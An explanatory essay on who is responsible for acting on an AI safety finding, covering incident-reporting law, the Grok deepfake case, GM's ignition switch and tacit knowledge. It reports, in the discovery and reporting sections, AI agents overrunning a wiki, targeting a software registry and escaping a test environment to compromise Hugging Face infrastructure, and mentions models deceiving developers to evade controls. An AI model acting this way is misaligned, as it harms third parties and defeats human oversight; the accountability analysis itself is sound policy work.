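# Who must act on an AI safety finding after the system's builders have left

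## Why a safety finding can be left without an owner

A safety finding is evidence, from a test, an incident or a report, that a system may cause serious harm. The evidence can come from a company's own testers, outside researchers, journalists or users, but it changes nothing until someone takes corrective action, which means changing, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the system. Choosing the right action requires knowledge of the system, and the people who know it best, those who designed, trained and tested it, change jobs. Regulators mostly learn how an AI system works by asking the company that makes it. If the builders have left, the answer comes from people who may know the system only from its documentation.

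A British case from 2026 has most of these elements. Elon Musk's company xAI built the chatbot Grok, and the social network X embedded a version of it in its service. The law firm CMS notes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* that this gave a much wider audience access to Grok's ability to make deepfakes. Reports followed that people were using it to make sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. It had also received a reply from xAI and was asking that company for urgent clarification of how it was protecting UK users, but had not decided whether xAI's own compliance needed investigating. The news agency Reuters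 tested Grok from outside and found that it still produced sexualised images even when the user said the subject had not consented, as CNA reports in *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* that the past year's departures also included the general counsel, the chief financial officer and the head of product engineering. X's chief executive had left the previous July without a successor. International Business Times UK reports in *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* that several senior figures also left a trust and safety team that was already small. Critics blame those departures for Grok's weakness, but to show a causal link they would need evidence about who built and tested the image feature, and when those people left.

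By October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not yet decided whether X had complied with the law. If it thinks X failed, it must send X a provisional view and let it respond before making a final decision. In the meantime, the companies had made some corrections in response to the finding. X tightened its age restrictions on pornography, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) limited what British users could do with the standalone Grok.

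### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who asks who was responsible for what Grok did might want to know whose job it was to deal with reports of harm. They might instead be asking about accountability, meaning who has to answer for a decision or omission and face consequences for it. A lawyer would more likely mean liability, or whom a court can order to pay or a regulator can fine. An engineer might mean who can change the system.

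One person can hold all four in a small firm, but in a large one they are easily divided. A head of safety may be responsible for acting on a finding without having the power to delay a product. An engineer with access to the model may have the power to act but no instructions to use it. The company is liable, but it can act only through people like these two.

Philosophers have divided responsibility in other ways. In 1968, H.L.A. Hart distinguished role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) takes his list as a starting point. Hart's "capacity" concerns whether a person can reason and control their own conduct, which many people can do without being able to change Grok's code.

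The most common confusion is between responsibility and liability. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that a focus on who must pay compensation leaves out the duties people have because of their roles. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) retells a 1932 case in which an American court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though this was common practice, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that sank. Later tug owners could learn from the ruling what courts expected of them, but the cargo was already lost. Somebody handling a safety finding is in the position of the tug's owner before the voyage, and needs to know whose job it is to prevent the harm.

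### Five conditions for anything to happen

Nobody corrects a system in response to a finding until five conditions hold together.

1. Someone receives it. A warning in a general complaints queue, or with a customer who never passes it on, has no recipient in the sense that matters.
2. Someone understands it. They can tell what the test showed, whether the failure will recur and what in the system might be producing it.
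3. Someone has authority over the system, and may decide to restrict it or take it out of use.
4. Someone has the means to change it: access to the model or to the filters around it, along with the staff, the computing power and the money.
5. There is a deadline, with a consequence for missing it.

Five different people can meet these conditions if they are in touch with one another. A developer can lack the necessary understanding of its system even while the builders still work there, and their departure makes this worse. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, observe that companies revise their most advanced models without a published schedule, and that the owners only weakly understand the new abilities and limits that result.

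A company can meet a deadline without removing harmful material if the deadline is only for explaining or reviewing the problem. Ofcom's 9 January deadline was for an explanation. In a separate matter, X promised Ofcom in May that it would review user reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X's first quarterly figures met those targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X was taking the illegal material down.

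### Who can do what

The developer trains the model and can retrain it, add safeguards or stop supplying it. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" for whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), reports good arguments for holding developers accountable, since they make the critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge of what they made. But developers don't see everything that happens after release, and they can't identify every risk before it.

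The deployer puts the model into a particular service, as X did with Grok. It decides who may use the model and for what, and it can switch a feature off the same day. It may also fine-tune the model by training it further on its own material, which can remove dangers or add them. But it usually can't rebuild the underlying model or say with confidence why the model behaves as it does. One group that wrote to NTIA still wanted regulators to concentrate on deployers, because their decisions most shape the effect on the public. NTIA thought both sides should be accountable and should share information, with developers describing intended uses and deployers reporting what actually happened. That seems right, but it also means that each can reasonably expect the other to act first.

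An outside evaluator can produce the finding and repeat the test until nobody doubts it, but has no authority over the system. Kierans and colleagues point out that the companies themselves, or evaluators under contract to test the finished product, do most of the safety checking on the most powerful models. A contracted evaluator may get better access than a journalist, but depends on its client for that access. A journalist can publish without anyone's permission, but sees only the chatbot's output.

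That leaves the regulator, which can compel answers and, in many legal systems, impose penalties, but cannot retrain a model. The issues Ofcom lists in its investigation of X are how the company assessed risk, how easily users could report illegal content and how the company made moderation decisions. A regulator can learn a lot from these questions about procedure, but to find out why the model kept producing the images, it would have to ask someone who knew the model.

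### Many hands, and a gap

With so many contributors, it tends to be hard to establish who is at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame those at the top of the hierarchy or to hold everyone collectively responsible. He wanted to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion.

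In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects some familiar excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because, if it excused one official, it would excuse all the others too, and no one would be responsible. Ignorance is no excuse when an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Yet he concedes that even after blame is shared out as fairly as possible, the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis is still larger than all the individual faults put together.

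Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996. According to a 2022 summary she co-wrote with Cooper, Laufer and others, it was one of four barriers to accountability that she described. The other three were that developers could dismiss errors as the bugs all software has, people could blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies could own software without being liable for it. The excuse about bugs has some truth for language models because, as Percy and d'Avila Garcez explain, nobody can yet lower their error rate on demand. It is a much weaker excuse for not fixing a particular failure that a tester has already demonstrated.

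A more radical argument is that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between real alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual transfers control from manufacturer to operator by setting out what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning after delivery doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.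 Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

This argument applies less well to a safety finding, because Matthias is concerned with harm that nobody could foresee, and a finding makes the next harm foreseeable. After Reuters reported what Grok did when told that a subject had not consented, nobody could use surprise as an excuse. The lift in his example also changes its own settings as it runs, whereas the model behind a chatbot generally changes when its developer releases a new version, so a person still chooses what the public gets. His point about opacity is stronger, since a neural network contains no list of what it has learned and testers have to infer that from its behaviour.

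Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in blame long before machines could learn, and that AI adds opacity to an old problem. They distinguish the gap in blame from three others. Two concern explanations, those individuals give each other and those public bodies give citizens. The third is a gap in what they call active responsibility, where the people who design, control or use a system are not sufficiently aware, able or motivated to prevent harm. This last gap matters most for an unhandled finding because it arises before there is any harm to blame someone for, and an organisation can close it without first settling philosophical questions about blame.

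### What the years add

Responsibility is spread over time as well as among people. Thompson writes that an organisation's design is the product of many decisions and non-decisions over a long period, and that some of the designers are no longer around. The people who knew about a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it.

Suppose an engineer leaves a filter out of a model because it blocks too many harmless requests, and takes a job elsewhere a few months later. Her successor has access to the model but can't tell whether the filter was left out deliberately or by mistake. When someone reports a safety finding about outputs the filter would have caught, he doesn't understand it. The engineer knows why the filter is missing, but she no longer has the access she would need to act on the finding. Neither has obviously done anything wrong. Some of what she knew was tacit knowledge,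 which people use in their work but haven't written down or can't.

The people who work on an AI system's safety can leave within a few years. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches in three and a half years at the company and then resigned, as The News International reports in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Staff can also be separated from a system without resigning, because a company can reorganise its safety staff, as OpenAI has, or move the team to the next model while the public is still using the previous one.

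### The legal answer

In law, the duty to act on a safety finding usually belongs to the organisation. Kierans and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have obligations because of what the models can do, regardless of their intended use. (The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.) A provider is normally a company, and a company's duties don't lapse when an employee resigns.

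Holding the organisation responsible is a good rule, and it gives a regulator someone to contact, but it does not assign the work to anyone inside the company. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts that we should fine and condemn organisations, and objects only to stopping there. He argues that individuals still have to respond on the organisation's behalf. If responsibility belongs to the organisation alone, its members are all equally to blame or all excused, and when everyone is responsible, no one is likely to act. When Ofcom contacted X in January, X had a legal duty to protect its users, but it had no chief executive, and the model had come from xAI. Somebody still had to work out whose engineers could explain the images and who could order a change.

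Thompson proposes naming particular people in advance who must monitor how the organisation works and make or recommend changes, so that if they fail everyone knows whom to blame. He admits the irony that this adds to the number of people involved. A harder problem, which he also recognises, is that such an overseer must be both independent and well informed, yet much of the information comes from years inside the organisation and from friends who still work there. "Knowing more may require depending more," Thompson writes. For example, an engineer at xAI who could explain Grok is paid by the company, while Ofcom is not paid by xAI but has to ask it for information.

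## How a finding reaches someone with a duty to act

Evidence of a danger in an AI system usually passes through several people before the danger is corrected. Someone discovers the problem and reports it. Someone at the company sorts the report from the others (triage) and assigns it to an owner, who is responsible for getting the problem dealt with. The owner or a more senior colleague decides what to do. Engineers make the correction, someone checks that it worked, and someone closes the case. A small company may combine several of these steps, and a finding can stall at any of them.

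Lawmakers have set deadlines of days or even hours for reporting a problem, but they have written much less about who inside a company must take responsibility for it, how soon the company must fix it, or who judges whether the fix worked.

### Discovery

A finding starts with whoever notices it, who may be a tester, a user or a stranger. The process stalls if nobody is looking, or if the person who sees something odd doesn't recognise it as dangerous.

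In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself) reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The discovery came in August, the Australian government received notice in September, and a hearing followed in October. No one had a finding to act on before August, and the government, whose portal it was, didn't have it until September. A reporting deadline can shorten the delay between discovery and notice, but not the delay before discovery. If the deadline runs from the moment a company becomes aware of a problem, a company that monitors its systems badly has longer before it must report.

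The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is meant to help findings reach the companies that make the most capable models. Under Measure 9.1, companies that sign it look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users, and companies that build on the model, how to report incidents to them. Measure 3.5 adds monitoring after release and suggests methods such as anonymous reporting channels and payments for people who find flaws. Signatories must consider these methods but have considerable freedom in how hard they look.

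Outsiders can still be the first to make a finding public. The Spanish news agency EFE reported in *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* that thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July 2026. Four security researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), people had made only about 20 edits to the wiki in the previous decade, so it can't have had many regular users to raise the alarm. The researchers published their findings in early September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models.

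### Reports from outside the company

An outsider who finds a flaw may not know where to send the evidence, or may fear that the company will close their account or sue. If they send it, the company may reply that its reporting programme covers stolen passwords and broken web pages but not what the model writes.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose borrowing from software security, where researchers have had recognised ways to disclose vulnerabilities for decades. They want outsiders to use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of conduct, and developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. They also want a shared body to coordinate reports, because the same flaw often exists in several companies' models and a report to one developer doesn't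 reach the others.

The standard form is probably the most useful of these ideas when the builders have left. A complaint that "the chatbot told me something dangerous" needs an expert to interpret it, but a report that records the model version, the exact inputs and how often the failure recurs lets a newcomer reproduce the problem without having worked on the model. Easier reporting also brings more weak reports, so the company needs people who can tell them from the serious ones. A published report may also help someone misuse the flaw before the developer has fixed it, and fixing it can be slow. A software company can often correct a faulty line of code, whereas an AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter that a reworded request might still get past.

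Developers who sign the EU Code already offer some of this. Under Measure 3.5, they give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They promise no legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who keep to certain conditions, such as not misusing confidential user data. They can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. (A signatory can skip the access if the model counts as no riskier than a comparable one already judged safe.)

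These promises protect evaluators the company has chosen to give access to, so someone who stumbles on a flaw while using an ordinary chatbot may not benefit. The 30-day limit applies only to how long the company can delay publication. The company need not have fixed anything by then, though the prospect of bad publicity may encourage it to. Developers' own schemes can be narrower still. In 2025 OpenAI offered vetted researchers $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent, and participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

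### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Once the company knows about a problem, it may have to tell a public body. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California enacted its own reporting requirement that September in SB 53, and New York did the same in December with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

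EU rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines in days. Separate rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or form part of a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 73* page has the text on reporting incidents with these systems, and its *Article 20* page has the text on correcting the systems.

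| Rule | What sets it off | First report | Duty to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 9.3 | A serious incident involving a signatory's model | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Under Measure 4.2, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary if its risks are not acceptable |
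| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | Investigate without delay, and take corrective action |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act | If the system presents a risk, tell the authorities; no number of days | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate |
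| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None of its own |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | None of its own |

In California the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. The law does not separately require developers to fix what they report. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they must fix a problem only to the extent that their own framework commits them to doing so. New York takes much the same approach.

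Under the Code, the clock starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. The first report has to cover seven things:

- when the incident happened;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
- what material shows its involvement;
- what the company has done or will do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

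After that, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The company can leave the root cause analysis out of the first report and supply it in an update or the final one. The analysis must cover what the model produced, what led it to do so and which safeguards failed. The delay is sensible, because nobody can properly explain a model's failure in two days, but it also means that a company that has lost everyone who understood the model can easily meet its first deadline. If the company still can't give a root cause later, it can record that it doesn't yet have the information.

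Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have a strong reason to sign because EU regulators will assume that signatories that follow the Code comply with the Act. Meta announced that it would not sign. A company that has not signed is still legally required to report without undue delay, but not within a fixed number of days.

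The rules' start dates also leave gaps. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The older models, whose builders have had the most time to leave, therefore come under the rules last. For high-risk systems, the reporting duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* page gives the same dates for the duty to correct.

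### Findings that nobody has to report

Suppose that a tester in a closed laboratory gets a model to produce working instructions for a nerve agent. Nobody makes the nerve agent, and the tester writes up the result. This is about as serious as a safety finding can be, but it is not a "serious incident". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several kinds of harm:

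- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All of these are things that have already happened.

The Code partly covers the rest. A signatory may have to update its Model Report after a "near miss", meaning a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, or after a new test suggests that its earlier risk assessment was wrong. The report describes the model's risks and safeguards and goes to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. But the signatory has to update the report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has been materially undermined, and the signatory makes that judgment first. It then has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the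 update, and five business days after approving it to give the AI Office access, so it can take weeks over a dangerous test result without missing a deadline.

California's definition is slightly wider in one respect. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is hurt. It excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible, because developers would otherwise have to report their own successful tests and might run fewer of them. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, so some test results will reach it that way, though not as urgent warnings.

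The rules are less clear when a test itself causes harm. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But the European Commission's *Recital 115* page describes a duty to report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

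OpenAI does not seem to have treated every episode the same way. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about this and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If that is right, there may have been nothing to report. Euractiv thinks the company may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly, and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be.

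Press reports leave it unclear whether OpenAI reported the German wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. But on 7 September, EFE had quoted a Commission spokesman, who was answering questions about the wiki, as confirming that "an incident report" from OpenAI had arrived. He wouldn't say when it arrived, and he may have meant the report on Hugging Face. The AI Office presumably knows which incident the report covered, but the owner of a website that thousands of agents have been using would have trouble finding out.

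### Triage, and how General Motors mislaid a switch

Inside the company, the finding next goes to whoever sorts incoming reports. If they put it in the wrong category, it stalls, because the category determines who sees it next and how quickly. The best-documented example is General Motors, whose board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, in 2014 to find out why the company had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a defective ignition switch.

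According to the Valukas report, a GM engineer approved the ignition switch in 2002 even though it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

GM received complaints about stalling around the launch of the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004, and its engineers reproduced the problem. They classified it as a customer convenience issue because a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road, with effort. They missed the connection with the airbags, even though GM had designed the airbags to switch off when the key was in the position that stalled the car. Because of the classification, GM weighed the cost of fixing the ignition switch against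 the cost of fixing other annoyances. In 2005 it closed an inquiry without changing the switch because no solution made an acceptable business case.

In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number, which made the problem much harder to find. When other GM staff later investigated crashes in which the airbags had failed, they noticed that the failures were concentrated in cars up to the 2007 model year. Company records listed the same switch for the newer cars, so the switch didn't seem to explain the difference. They asked the engineer whether it had changed, and he said it had not. He later said he did not remember authorising the new part.

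The designer still worked at GM during all of this, but his answer sent the investigators in the wrong direction. Being able to reach the designer is therefore not enough to keep a company safe. A written record of the change would have been more useful to the investigators than his answer.

Meanwhile, Valukas found, the problem went from committee to committee, and hardly anyone could say who had been responsible for a decision. Staff described a "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out, and a "GM salute", with arms folded and fingers pointing outwards at other people. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took apart an older switch and a newer one and saw that they were different. Even then, GM did not announce a recall until February 2014. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and the fund GM set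 up for victims eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM had legally been a new company since its 2009 bankruptcy, so the courts had to rule on what it owed for the old company's conduct.

An AI company has a great advantage over GM, because it can change a model on its own servers for every user at once, without persuading millions of people to visit a dealer. But this also makes it easier to repeat what GM did when it changed the switch and kept the same part number. A developer can alter a model, or the filters around it, without changing the name that users see. The family's expert could compare an old switch with a new one, but an outsider usually can't get last spring's version of a chatbot, so if the developer hasn't recorded the change, there may be no way to discover it. Models that anyone can download have the opposite problem, because the old version survives on other people's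 computers and the developer can't recall it.

A recital in the Code warns that the information leading up to an incident is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident. Signatories therefore agree to keep track of relevant information beforehand.

### Finding an owner

After triage, someone has to take responsibility for the problem. Work stalls when several people could each reasonably think the problem belongs to someone else, as the committees at GM did.

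Measure 8.1 of the Code requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing the risks from their models, including the response to serious incidents. One accepted way is to give the job to senior executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. These executives can delegate parts of it to the managers below them. A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, supports and monitors the process. Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give all these people suitable staff, money and computing power, as well as "access to information and knowledge".

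One argument for making the head of product responsible for the problem is that they can order a change to the product, which a safety adviser often can't. But they also have the most to lose from the change, which is why the Code puts a second executive beside them. The Code assigns responsibility only for risks in general, so even in a fully compliant company, a particular finding could circulate for a month without action because it affects two products and each manager thinks the other is responsible for it.

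Responsibility is harder to assign when work is shared with an outside company. In 2026, tests run with the contractor Irregular turned out to be misconfigured, and the laboratory and the contractor had each handled part of the task. When work is split this way, each party can check its own part carefully and still miss a mistake in how the parts fit together. The people who know what the model can do and the people who know how the test is set up work for different employers, so a finding that requires both kinds of knowledge has no obvious owner. The Code's reporting commitments apply to the signatory, which would be the laboratory, so the laboratory would depend on the contractor to tell it promptly when something looked odd. The two could avoid some of this confusion by naming one person, before the test begins, who has the authority to stop it and must receive any report about it.

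California has a modest remedy for findings that come from a company's own staff. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel for reports of serious danger and give each person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. It would be embarrassing to report month after month that no one had looked into the problem, so the updates put some pressure on the company to investigate, though they don't guarantee that someone able to fix the problem will take responsibility for it.

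### Decision and correction

The person who now has the finding can restrict the system or take it off the market, but often has a reasonable case for waiting. The test result may have been a fluke, or customers may depend on the feature. Waiting another week would also bring better evidence, but that will still be true the following week. A regulator with the power to restrict the model can force a decision, but only if it knows that one is needed.

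Article 20 allows the least delay. A provider with "reason to consider" that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A bad test result can be enough, even without an incident or a victim, if it shows that the system doesn't meet the Act's requirements. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported it. Of the duties in these laws, this comes closest to a duty to act on a safety finding alone. It doesn't apply yet, and when it does, it will cover high-risk systems but not general-purpose models as such.

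For the most capable general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent is Measure 4.2 of the Code. If a signatory finds that the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then improve the safeguards and reassess the risks before going any further. Each company decides what risk is acceptable, though CSET points out that companies must define their limits in advance and so can't quietly move them when a launch is approaching. Written limits should also help a new owner, who can compare a test result with a threshold without having helped choose it.

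A quick correction can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes, but the Article does not require it to wait for their permission. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. This seems a reasonable compromise when a system is still hurting people, provided that the provider keeps a copy of the faulty version for the authority to investigate.

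### Checking the fix and closing the case

The engineers who made the correction usually have to check it, and the check often stalls because everyone wants to move on. GM could measure the force needed to turn the new switch and compare it with the specification, but a chatbot has no equivalent measurement. An engineer can repeat the prompt that caused the trouble, but a refusal shows only that the model now refuses that prompt. A proper check needs variations on the prompt, and someone who knows how the original tester found the flaw will think of better ones than someone who has only read the ticket.

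Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to repeat its risk assessment after adding safeguards, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to repeat the test that failed. Outsiders sometimes do so anyway, as Reuters did with Grok.

Closing the case is also largely up to the company. Under the Code, an incident is "resolved" when the signatory has adopted corrective measures to put right the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. A signatory could adopt measures that don't work very well and still start the 60-day period for its final report. The Code also sets no deadline for resolving an incident. A company that can't work out why its model failed, perhaps because the people who trained it have left, can keep sending the AI Office an update every four weeks while the incident stays open.

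## What knowledge leaves with the builders

When the people who trained a model leave, the company keeps the model, the code and whatever they wrote down. An engineer who leaves a filter out of a model can explain why in one sentence, and if she writes it down, her successor has what he needs. Better note-taking would not solve the whole problem, because experts also know things they have never managed to write down. Other industries have had to work without that knowledge after their experts left.

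### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge". He wrote in 1966 that people can know more than they can tell. In one of his examples, they can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie uses the example of riding a bicycle in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Adults teach children to ride by showing them what to do and letting them make mistakes, rather than by giving them written instructions.

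Harry Collins, another sociologist, found that physicists depend on tacit knowledge too. He followed a new type of laser as it spread from its designers to universities elsewhere. Even with specific written instructions, other laboratories could not make the laser work until they had exchanged visits with a laboratory that had a working one, or at least been in close contact with its staff. The designers didn't know exactly which of the things they did made the laser work, so they could not have put them all in the instructions.

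Written knowledge survives if enough people keep copies, but tacit knowledge, as MacKenzie points out, fades without practice and dies out if nobody learns it from the people who have it. Later generations can sometimes re-create it, but they have nothing complete to copy, so the work may be as hard as it was the first time. They may also not know whether they have recovered the old skill or invented a new one. If a new team at an AI company repeated an old safety test and got a different result, it would have trouble telling whether the model had changed or the team was running the test in a way that the old team would have recognised as wrong.

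### Programs and their authors

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program is hard to hand on even though its code is written down. In his view, programmers mainly produce their own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and the code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory, in this sense, can do a task and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

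A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is. She can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and she needs to see this to change the program well. Naur thought that rules could not capture this sense of resemblance, any more than they could capture how people recognise a tune.

His best example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend a compiler that group A had written, and group A gave them annotated code, full documentation and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored what the compiler could already do, although the documentation discussed it at length. These additions would have ruined the design, but group A spotted the mistakes at once and suggested simple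 alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

Naur also describes a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, and they relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. They couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at individual sites, who had the documentation and full guidance, regularly ran into problems that the first group solved easily.

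Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and people discover that it is dead only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A chatbot could be dead in this sense for a year without its users noticing, and a safety finding might be the first thing to require a change that nobody knows how to make.

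He goes further and calls reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible". Two cases that he had seen or heard about can't establish that, and he admits that a new team would rarely have to rely on documentation alone, because it usually includes someone with some knowledge of the original theory. But the compiler case is good evidence for a weaker but still worrying claim, that capable, motivated people with complete documents can make serious mistakes that the original builders would see immediately.

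### The bomb designers' judgement

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments have spent heavily on recording how to make them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if everyone stopped designing the weapons and no new generation learned from the existing designers, humanity would in an important but qualified sense have "uninvented" them. Building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

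Part of the evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who spoke only about unclassified matters. The designers used large computer programs to predict how a bomb would explode. One said the programs explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only 50%. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25% of it. Designers made up for this by judging which parts of a program to trust and how much an ageing component or a quirk of manufacture would matter.

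Nuclear weapons designers learned their judgement by working alongside senior colleagues. A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". The laboratories still tried to record what they could. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described scientists in secret vaults compiling an archive called the Knowledge Preservation Project. They feared that without it the country might not be able to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years.

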